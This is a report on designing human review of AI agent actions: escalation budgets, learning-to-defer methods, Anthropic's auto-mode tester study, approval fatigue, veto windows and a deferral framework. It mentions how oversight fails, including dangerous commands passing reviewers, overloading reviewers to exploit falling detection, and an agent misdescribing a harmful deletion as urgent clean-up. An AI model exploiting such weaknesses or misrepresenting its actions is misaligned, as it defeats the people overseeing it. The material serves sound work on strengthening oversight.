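Real queues are probably worse than these figures, because false alarms tend to arrive together. If nobody has configured the monitor to recognize a new repository as the company's, every agent that pushes code there will trigger a false alarm.

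If the agents run all night but reviewers work only from nine to five, about 278 cases will be waiting each morning. Five reviewers would need until about half past three in the afternoon to clear them and the new cases that arrive in the meantime. Whether an action can wait that long depends on its veto window or on what would be lost by keeping it on hold.

An escalation budget therefore has to be smaller than the number of cases reviewers could handle working nonstop. Two reviewers could in theory judge 576 cases in 24 hours, but an organisation that wants answers within about 10 minutes can send them only about 410. The budget has to be lower still to allow for breaks, handovers and the decline in judgement over long sessions.

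### Which cases are worth a review

A review is useful only if it improves the outcome, which depends on the reviewer as well as on the risk of the action. Risk here means the chance that the action is dangerous multiplied by the harm it would do. So when the monitor flags more cases than the budget allows, reviewing the riskiest first may not be the best use of that budget.

Ranking cases by risk doesn't always make the best use of a reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer has five minutes to check one of two actions. In the first, an agent wants to run a long, obscure script that has a 30% chance of causing $10,000 in harm, an expected loss of $3,000. The reviewer would notice the danger only one time in ten, so the review prevents an average of $300 in harm. In the second, an agent wants to delete a cluster job that has a 5% chance of belonging to somebody else and would cost $50,000 to repeat,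 an expected loss of $2,500. The reviewer can look up the owner and would catch the mistake nine times in ten, so this review prevents an average of $2,250 in harm, even though the expected loss is lower.

For an action that would otherwise run, the expected benefit of a review is:

benefit = p × c × H − (1 − p) × w × D − t

The first term is the harm prevented, where p is the chance that the action is dangerous, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and H is the harm it would do. The second term is the loss from mistakes, where w is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmless action and D is the resulting loss. The last term, t, is the cost of the reviewer's time. If reviews differ in length, the organisation should rank cases by benefit per minute.

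If the monitor would block the action without a review, the reviewer helps mainly by approving harmless work, and can do damage by approving something dangerous. An action that is almost certainly dangerous is therefore a poor candidate for review, since the monitor can block it. If reviewing the obscure script is a poor use of time, the monitor could refuse it rather than let it run, and tell the agent to break the work into steps that a person can check.

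In data from Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to run a particular action. A reviewer might therefore do more good by reading one plan than by answering a dozen permission prompts, though the gap isn't proof of that. People may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and most single commands contain nothing to object to.

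Nobody knows p or H precisely, and the monitor's estimate of p may be wrong in the cases that matter. Jarmak suggests considering an action's consequences, whether it is reversible, how novel it is, whether monitors disagree about it, how good the evidence is, and whether a qualified person is available. Jarmak also warns against hiding these factors inside an unexplained risk score. A single score is hard to avoid when software has to rank hundreds of cases, but the system can still show the reviewer the factors behind it.

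### Choosing between the monitor and a person

Machine-learning researchers study a version of this problem under the name "learning to defer". An older method, rejection learning, passes a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right, because passing on a case achieves little if it is as hard for people as for the model.

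Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added limits on how many cases each person can review. Without such limits, the best rule could be to send every case to the best reviewer. Their system first estimates the chance that a bank account application is fraudulent. A second model predicts whether each analyst would judge that application correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's opinion per case. A solver then assigns the whole batch to minimize losses from errors without exceeding anyone's capacity.

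In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, whose chance of error varied with the details of each application, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across scenarios compared with other methods. This gain is modest, and the simulated analysts' errors followed a stable pattern. Real reviewers' error patterns change as they tire and learn, and an organisation that sees 17 real dangers a day would need a long time to learn which reviewers are good at catching which kind.

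Fraud was also more common in these tests, at about 1.1% of applications, or 55 times the base rate in the running example. In both settings, though, deferral should depend on the reviewer's likely accuracy as well as the monitor's uncertainty.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) studies the related question of how to decide which of two failure rates a whole population has, for example whether 1% or 2% of an agent's programs are faulty. For each item, the tester has three options, each with a price: ask an AI judge, ask a person, or ask the AI first and then decide whether a person should check its answer.

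They proved a lower bound on the cost of any such test that keeps both kinds of error below chosen limits. They also designed a procedure, SCALE, that tracks how strongly the evidence favours one rate over the other and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Until then, it chooses the next source of evidence by weighing how much each would add against its cost. As the permitted error rates shrink towards zero, SCALE's cost approaches the lower bound.

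In simulations that varied the price of human review, SCALE cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. In simulations that made the error limits stricter, it cost up to 39% less. Most of the saving came at intermediate prices, because the procedure uses people for nearly everything when human review is cheap enough and relies almost entirely on the AI when it is very expensive.

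SCALE's reasoning about follow-up also applies to escalation. Once the AI has given its report, a person's answer is useful only for what it adds to that report, so people should check the reports that leave a lot of doubt. SCALE does not tell an organisation whether to stop a particular deletion, because it can leave an individual item unresolved once there is enough information about the population, and its mathematics treats every human answer as true.

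### Setting capacity by the day

Alves and colleagues point out that balancing people's work over a month is different from balancing it daily. Suppose reviewers can judge 500 cases a day, or 15,000 in a 30-day month, and the monitor flags an average of 417 a day, or about 12,500 a month. The monthly total is within capacity, but if a software release produces 1,500 flags in one day, reviewers can't judge 1,000 of them that day. They may have spare time the following weekend, but that is too late for actions that needed an answer within the hour.

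For fast agents, even a day may be too long a period over which to count cases. A team that can handle 500 cases spread over eight hours would be overwhelmed if 300 of them arrived before lunch. The period should be no longer than a case can safely wait.

Capacity also changes with holidays, illness and shifts, so Alves and colleagues set the limits when the system assigns cases, not when they train it. They argue against a common training method that focuses on the cases the model will keep and neglects those it is likely to pass on. If too few people are available, the model has to judge cases it never learned to handle. A fast monitor has the same weakness if its designers assume that a person will always take the hard cases.

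The solver has one advantage over a fast monitor because it receives the whole day's batch before assigning anything. A monitor has to decide whether to escalate each action as it arrives, even though a worse one may come ten minutes later. It can approximate the solver by escalating a case only if the expected benefit of review exceeds a threshold, and raising that threshold as the queue grows.

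Some companies, such as the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, can already change the escalation thresholds of their customer-service agents when staffing is tight. This is sensible for booking questions, but riskier for an agent with access to a live database. If cases below the threshold go ahead without review, the organisation has the least protection on its busiest days. Blocking those cases keeps the protection but slows the agents.

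### Each question delays the others

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026), a paper about several agents that share one person, gives the OpenTable example. One agent is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is working on a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped, and answering one first delays the other.

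According to the queue formula, when a reviewer who can handle 12 cases an hour receives 10, each extra case adds about three hours of waiting in total, half an hour for itself and two and a half hours for other cases. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, each extra case adds about 48 hours. An agent that considers only its own wait will therefore ask far too often.

In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that lacks information can search for it, continue with work that does not depend on it, or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

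One result is that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking earlier, because it can carry on while the person answers and so loses little time. Another is that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always give the best order, because the best question to answer next depends on which other questions are waiting and whether the agents that asked them might find their own answers.

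Finding the best order takes too much computation once there are more than a few tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, and use the difference to estimate how much sharing a person adds to the cost of two tasks. Across 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, decisions based on these estimates cost on average only 0.07% more than the best possible ones, and 18% to 31% less than three standard rules for when to ask. The method also had the lowest average cost in a trial with AI agents carrying out purchasing tasks.

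These questions are about missing information, and the model assumes that the person always answers correctly. Safety escalations differ because an agent should not be able to approve a deletion it requested by searching for more information. It could still check who owns the job before the request reaches a reviewer, and withdraw the request if the job belongs to someone else. Auto mode similarly reduces the number of cases that reach a person by returning its refusals to the agent first.

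### What review costs

Published figures for the cost of human review are scarce. The one the press has quoted comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which gives prices as of July 2026. McKinsey estimates that for an AI agent handling customer service in a bank, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the costs that vary with use, and AI companies' charges for tokens make up 20 to 25%.

McKinsey attributes its figures to its own analysis and work with clients but does not describe a sample or method. The estimate is also for a regulated business where risk experts do much of the checking. McKinsey notes that tasks such as writing code use far more tokens, so oversight would be a smaller share of their cost.

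If the estimate is about right, the bank would save much more by reducing review than by buying cheaper models. Halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about an eighth at most. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. That makes sense where reviews catch little, but a bank that just reviews fewer cases will also save money, and the cost of what it misses may not appear for months.

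McKinsey also expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on a new customer. Escalation rates can be compared only if they count the same thing, and this one counts whole runs, while the running example's 0.42% counts single actions. If each action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 10% of runs with 26 screened actions will contain at least one false alarm, as will about 20% of runs with 56.

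The running example has no published wage, so suppose an hour of review costs $60. The full pipeline's 417 cases would then cost about $2,100 a day, or $125 for each dangerous action that reaches a reviewer. Reviewing everything the first stage flags would cost about $42,600 a day, or about $19,500 for each additional dangerous action that reaches a reviewer. Some organisations would pay that to save a production database, but they would also need about 90 people reviewing for eight hours a day, and each reviewer would see a dangerous action only about once every five days.

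## How well reviewers judge as escalations increase

In the running example, about 17 dangerous actions a day reach a human reviewer, who still has to recognise them. Anthropic measured how often people recognise dangerous actions in a study published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

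The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
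| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too.

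These testers would have done more damage as the second tier. If the system had held all 937 flagged commands for them and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have released 800, and the two tiers together would have stopped only 13% of the dangerous commands. That is probably too pessimistic, since a person who knows that a monitor has flagged a command should read it more carefully than a routine prompt. But a reviewer who can approve flagged commands can overrule correct flags as well as false alarms.

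Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The steep decline explains only a small share of the dangerous commands that testers approved. If every tester had kept the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874, so shorter shifts would not prevent most of these approvals. Part of the decline may not be fatigue, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and may be over-represented among those who reached 50. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers were in each group.

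### How much weight the study can bear

The company was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. It has not published the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they happened to suit the classifier. The 89% is at least close to the 83% of real overeager actions that auto mode blocked in Anthropic's earlier test.

The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. Even if real developers caught three times as many of the commands as these testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's share.

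Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about prompt injection.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence on approval habits. In its survey, 203 developers who use coding agents reported how often they approve seven types of action without close review. In all, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and outside services.

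Developers who reviewed code carefully did not reliably take the same care when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice (70%), than among those who did not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning people about the danger is therefore unlikely to be enough. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and people may underestimate how often they approve actions without close review.

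Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varies with trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and should not count as a stable preference. If an organisation trains its monitor on past approvals, the monitor could learn to allow actions that reviewers approved only because they were tired.

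### What real sessions add

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence of how well users detect danger. If one action in 5,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would refuse 0.02% of prompts. Users refuse 3%, or 150 times as many. Most of those refusals are presumably for other reasons, such as a harmless command the user didn't want. The same users reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to say no.

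Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data, and a model graded each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of harm, where 0 was a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

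Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. These sessions involved real work with real consequences, which the tester study lacked.

But users chose their own mode, and those whose mistakes would do the most damage may have chosen manual approval. If developers follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if the reviewing is better.

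The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 but one auto mode session in 300, serious harm would be more common in auto mode, at about 8 sessions in 100,000 compared with 6.3. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic has not published the real ones, which may well favour auto mode. Comparing the percentages gives a reason to doubt that manual approval prevents much harm, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents more.

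### Why people miss rare dangers

In the tester study, the effects of fatigue are hard to separate from the effects of dangerous prompts being rare. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts may be tired, but also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless. These problems need different remedies, because a break helps with tiredness but doesn't make dangerous prompts more common.

For two decades, psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same effect in searches of mammograms, skin images and road scenes.

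Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too, and most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Detection of rare targets increased only when the group inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms also increased, so people may have become readier to report a target without getting much better at recognising one.

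*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, unlike the signals in older vigilance experiments, which appeared only briefly. An action on hold also stays in view, although a shell command is otherwise unlike a bag on a screen. People can miss a rare danger even with unlimited time to look, perhaps because they have stopped thinking about the task. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

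### Whether filtering helps the reviewer

A fast monitor makes dangerous actions more common among the cases a reviewer sees. In the running example, one action in 5,000 is dangerous before filtering, and one flagged case in 25 is dangerous afterwards. People miss rare targets more often in visual search. If the same is true when they approve commands, reviewers should miss a smaller share of the dangerous actions among the flagged cases than they would without filtering.

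Reviewers will probably benefit less than the search experiments suggest, for two reasons. One in 25 is still rare, since experimenters find high miss rates even when one picture in ten contains a target. The monitor also makes the cases harder to tell apart, because the harmless actions it flags are the ones that look dangerous, such as a push to an unfamiliar repository. In the search experiments, the pictures without a target need not look any more suspicious when targets become common.

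People seem to detect more when danger is common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on malicious requests. With a conventional prompt, participants stopped 45% of the malicious requests. With the best of four interfaces, they stopped 76%, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Even with the conventional prompt, they did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks, people and commands all differed, so the difference in how often danger appeared may explain only part of the gap. Real reviewers also don't get a stream in which half the cases are malicious.

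A more direct comparison had discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group first set rules for whether the system should allow, forbid or ask them about each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

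The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group asked to approve each action. Participants with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most of the excessive actions still reached them, and they approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. A third group, in which a model reviewed each action automatically, blocked 14.5 percentage points more than the group with rules, but about 5.6 fewer than the group asked to approve each action.

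Fewer prompts did not improve judgement in this experiment. It is a weak test of fatigue or rarity, though, because 18 actions are too few to tire anyone, and more than a third of them were excessive, so excessive actions were not rare. The groups also differed in more than the number of prompts, and people who have just written rules may trust the system to protect them.

No published experiment has tested the running example, in which 4% of the flagged cases that trained reviewers see are dangerous. The next table applies the detection rates from the studies above to this example. It assumes that the monitor flags 400 harmless actions and 16.6 of the day's 20 dangerous ones, and that a reviewer's decision is final.

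| What happens to flagged actions | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Harmless actions released |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks them all | 16.6 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Reviewers do as well as Hossain and colleagues' best group | 12.6 | 7.4 | 343 |
| Reviewers do as well as their conventional-prompt group | 7.5 | 12.5 | 367 |
| Reviewers detect as little as Anthropic's testers | 2.3 | 17.7 | Not measured |

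In every row with a reviewer, releasing the harmless actions also lets more dangerous ones go ahead than if the monitor had blocked everything it flagged. Auto mode avoids much of this tradeoff by returning refusals to the agent.

### Assigning cases to someone who tires

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method for deciding whether an AI model or a person should classify each image. FALCON takes into account how many images the person has already handled, whereas most research on learning to defer assumes that a person is as accurate on the last case of a shift as on the first.

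They assume that a person's accuracy first rises as the person warms up and then falls. If n is the number of cases handled so far, the two phases are:

warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n_peak)²

fatigue: accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − n_mid)))

n_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how sharply accuracy declines. One of their example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. In a session of 200 images, accuracy on that curve would peak after 10 cases, then fall to about 98% after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

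Sending an easy image to the person now therefore makes them slightly worse at a hard one later. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of which images to send as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a series of choices under a budget. The system bases each choice on the current image and the person's workload so far. It earns a point for each correct answer, whether from the person or the model, and must keep the number of images it sends to the person between two limits. During training, a penalty grows whenever the system goes outside those limits. The training also covers many different fatigue curves, so the system can work with a new person without first learning their curve.

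The experiments compared FALCON with four other methods on everyday photographs, colon tissue slides, microscope images of bone and photographs labelled by emotion. The score was accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between person and model. FALCON scored 74.0 on the everyday photographs, against 71.0 for the next best method, and led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points on the other three sets. When the simulated person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images, FALCON's lead grew to about four points, even though it had not trained on that pattern of decline.

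All the people in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve taken from real radiologists, whose detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but they applied it to simulated decisions on colon slides. In their model, every case is equally tiring and reviewers don't recover within a session.

Before using FALCON for escalations, an organisation would also have to make it weight missed dangers far more heavily than false alarms. FALCON counts every correct answer equally. When 4% of cases are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 96% of the time, so the system could learn to rate that reviewer highly. The organisation would also have to decide whether the monitor blocks or allows the cases it withholds from a tired reviewer.

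*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a later method that does not assume any particular curve. The system trains on sequences of a person's past answers and adjusts as it learns whether recent ones were correct. With simulated reviewers modelled on three people who had labelled photographs, it was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a method that ignored time. The gains were similar with the three people's actual answers, though the smallest could have been chance. On chest X-rays, with an exaggerated version of radiologists' drift over a working week, a standard measure of how well the system separates sick from healthy patients rose from 0.792 to 0.836.

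Most of the gain on photographs came from learning when the person usually gets worse. Withholding all feedback on whether recent answers were right reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for escalations, because an organisation seldom finds out promptly whether an approval was a mistake. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. In that situation, the system learns about the person only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to somebody who seems tired, it can't detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest sending that person an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use records of a person's performance to monitor individual workers.

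Tired people sometimes err towards false alarms rather than approval. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy scans in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Reviewers whose judgement shifted the same way would stop more harmless work, and the organisation would notice the resulting complaints sooner than it would notice missed dangers.

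### Turan's simulation of too many escalations

If each review makes the next one worse, an organisation could escalate so much that it becomes less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for coding agents. He labelled 125 proposed actions by hand, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and put 83 in the two categories that count as dangerous. A monitor gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer's reliability on the nth case was:

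reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 cases. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each case until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

Turan varied the threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that went ahead, whether because the monitor never escalated them or because the reviewer missed them.

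| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the monitor escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 receives 50 cases, including 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. Turan's formula gives an average reliability of 87%, so the reviewer catches about 8.7 of the dangerous cases. If the monitor is set to escalate more readily and sends 100 cases, including 11 dangerous ones, average reliability falls to about 56% and the reviewer catches only about 6.1.

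Turan says this follows from the fatigue curve he assumed and is not a finding about people. If reviewers' reliability stayed constant, an extra escalation could never reduce the number of dangers caught. The order of cases also matters, because an extra case does harm only when it comes before a dangerous one and uses up attention that the dangerous one needed. In this model, a reviewer who could take the riskiest cases first would lose nothing by going on to the rest. Real reviewers can't sort a whole day's cases this way, because agents are waiting for answers.

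The safest escalation rates in the table also send the reviewer far more cases than they have capacity for. At 64%, a reviewer with a capacity of 10 receives 80 cases and is least reliable from the 50th onwards. This is still the best rate because the monitor is weak on these hard actions, and a 20% chance of catching a dangerous one is better than none. The percentages would not apply to an organisation where one action in 5,000 is dangerous and nearly every extra escalation is harmless.

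As a rough check on Turan's curve, detection by Anthropic's testers fell with the number of prompts, as Turan assumes, but it began at about 17% instead of 100%. For an organisation whose reviewers start that low, poor detection is a bigger problem than finding the best escalation rate. Where detection falls with volume, somebody could also exploit this by overloading the reviewer.

Turan also examined what counts as a miss by having a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time.

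A model's answers in three roles may differ more or less than three people's would, and Turan's labels are one person's opinion. But if real reviewers differ this much, some of their apparent misses will be disagreements about how much risk to accept. Rest breaks won't reduce those disagreements, but an organisation can reduce them by writing down which risks its reviewers may accept. That would not have helped much in Anthropic's study, where most testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous.

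## How long a person has to stop an action

A reviewer who recognises a dangerous action can still be too late to stop it. Anthropic's testers had a prompt that stayed open until they answered, but many agent actions go ahead without an answer. In those cases, the reviewer has to finish the review before the harm becomes permanent.

### Adding up the delays

A person can prevent irreversible harm only if:

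detection + notification + queue + understanding + response < time to irreversible harm

The time available to stop an action starts running when the agent issues it. The fast monitor takes some of that time to detect the danger, and more passes before the reviewer notices the alert, which may be long after the software sent it. The case may then wait in a queue while the reviewer finishes others. After that, the reviewer needs time to understand the case, reach a decision and give the instruction, and the system needs time to carry it out.

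If an action does irreversible harm as soon as it takes effect, the right-hand side is the veto window. If someone can reverse the effects, the reviewer has longer, because undoing the action still prevents lasting harm.

Saving a second on any of the five delays helps equally, so an organisation should work on the longest one. In the running example, where two reviewers share a queue, the average case takes about 10 minutes, and roughly half of that is spent in the queue. The monitor takes only a few seconds, so doubling its speed would save very little, while a third reviewer or a clearer request could save minutes.

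### A file edit, a payment and a mass deletion

Suppose a reviewer takes 10 minutes in total. The times to irreversible harm below are invented but plausible for each kind of action.

| Action | Time to irreversible harm | Is 10 minutes soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control, which the team will release tomorrow | About a day | Yes |
| Payment that the bank will send in a batch at 5 p.m., issued at 2 p.m. | 3 hours | Yes |
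| Instant payment | A few seconds | No |
| Deletion of 2,000 cluster jobs, 20 a second | None for the first job, 100 seconds for the last | No |

A person has plenty of time to undo an agent's file edit if the old version is saved in version control. If it isn't, the loss is immediate, though the command may look much the same.

The batch payment and the instant payment could have the same amount, recipient and purpose, yet a reviewer has three hours to stop the batch payment and almost no time to stop the instant one. After an instant payment goes through, the organisation can usually only ask for the money back. A rule that escalates every payment above $1,000 would therefore let a reviewer stop the batch payment, but not the instant one unless the system also holds it.

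The mass deletion deletes another 20 jobs each second, so a reviewer who answered after one minute would still save 800 of them, but one who took the full 10 minutes would save none. Harm that accumulates like this has no single deadline. A late answer can still prevent some of it, but the value of answering falls quickly.

An action can't do any harm while it is on hold, so the reviewer's deadline depends on how much harm the delay does. Delaying most deletions does almost no harm, but if a disk is filling up and the deletion would free space on it, the reviewer has only until the disk is full.

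### What happens if nobody answers

An organisation has at least four ways to give a person a chance to intervene. The first two correspond to veto and consent on the scale of automation.

| Arrangement | Default on silence | Cost of a false alarm | When waiting is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless vetoed | The action runs when the window closes | A harmless action waits out the window | When the action is urgent and the window is long |
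| Hold until approved | The action does not run | The agent waits until somebody answers | When the action would prevent harm, or stopping halfway would cause it |
| Act and allow undo | The action stands | Some reviewing time, and lost work if the reviewer undoes it | The action doesn't wait, but a late or faulty undo can do harm |
| Slow the action down | The action continues at a reduced rate | The work takes longer | When the action is urgent, or unsafe while half finished |

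When reviewers respond quickly, holding each action until it is approved can cause less delay than letting it proceed unless vetoed within a set time. The monitor in the running example flags 400 harmless actions a day. If the system holds each one until a reviewer answers, and that takes 10 minutes on average, agents wait about 67 hours in total. If each action instead waits out a 30-minute veto window, the total is 200 hours. Letting reviewers release actions early removes most of this disadvantage. The veto arrangement is faster mainly when reviewers are slow, which is also when it gives the least protection.

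Which default to choose depends on the same quantities as the benefit of a review: the chance of danger (p), the harm (H) and the loss from a mistaken refusal (D). When nobody answers, refusing is better if:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

About 4% of the flagged actions in the running example are dangerous, so if no reviewer responds in time, the system should refuse any action whose potential harm is more than 24 times the loss from a mistaken refusal. If a mistaken refusal costs $50 of lost work, the threshold is $1,200. Losing a live database would do far more harm than that, whereas a file edit that someone can reverse usually wouldn't. A single default for all actions will therefore be wrong for many of them.

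Holding an action until a person approves it can cause harm when the action is a safety measure. An agent may want to cancel a stolen access token, take a leaking service offline or reverse a bad software release. If the monitor holds the request to cancel the token for 10 minutes, an attacker has 10 more minutes to use it. An organisation could list a few reversible protective actions that may run immediately. It should choose the list itself, because an agent that is about to delete the wrong jobs may describe the deletion as an urgent clean-up.

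A hold can also stop work at a bad point. If the monitor holds an agent's fifth of seven steps in a database migration, the application may be unable to use either the old structure or the new one. Asking for approval of the whole migration before it starts would be safer.

Letting an action proceed and undoing it later if necessary works well for file edits under version control. It works less well for payments, because getting the money back depends on someone else, and it doesn't work at all for leaked secrets. The time needed to undo an action also counts as part of the response time. If restoring a deleted database from a backup takes six hours, the organisation will be without it for just over six hours even if a reviewer presses "undo" five minutes after the deletion.

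Slowing an action delays irreversible harm even before a reviewer responds. If the system limits the agent to 10 deletions a minute, a reviewer who responds after 10 minutes can stop the agent at 100 jobs instead of finding all 2,000 deleted. The limit also makes a legitimate deletion of 2,000 jobs take over three hours instead of 100 seconds. If nobody responds, the agent still deletes everything. An organisation can prevent this by letting the agent delete the first 50 jobs slowly and having the system hold the rest.

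### Deferral and timeout in an agent framework

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software of the same name that sits between agents and their tools. The software permits, defers or denies each proposed action, and an action can run only once it is permitted. A deferral suspends the action until a person approves or rejects it, a timer expires, or other new information arrives.

When a person approves an action, the software adds the approval to its record of the current situation and evaluates the action again before deciding whether to release it. Suppose an agent asks in the morning to pay a supplier $4,000, and a reviewer approves the payment after lunch. If other agents have used up the day's spending limit in the meantime, the software can still refuse the payment. This second evaluation is a sensible protection for long holds because the facts may change while the request waits.

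It is less clear what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. When Faramesh can't reach a decision because of a fault, a missing policy or a timeout, it denies the action. But a deferral is already a decision, and Fatmi lists the expiry of a timer as one way for it to end without specifying the action's status afterwards. The action still can't run without a new permit, so silence alone does not release it. However, the rules don't seem to prevent an organisation from writing a policy that permits an action once its timer has expired. Held actions would then go ahead unless vetoed, perhaps without the reviewers knowing that this was the policy.

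Fatmi also guarantees that every action eventually receives a decision, but deferral counts as a decision, so an action could wait forever without violating the guarantee. An organisation that uses such a framework has to set the timer, decide what happens when it expires, and tell reviewers which default applies to each case.

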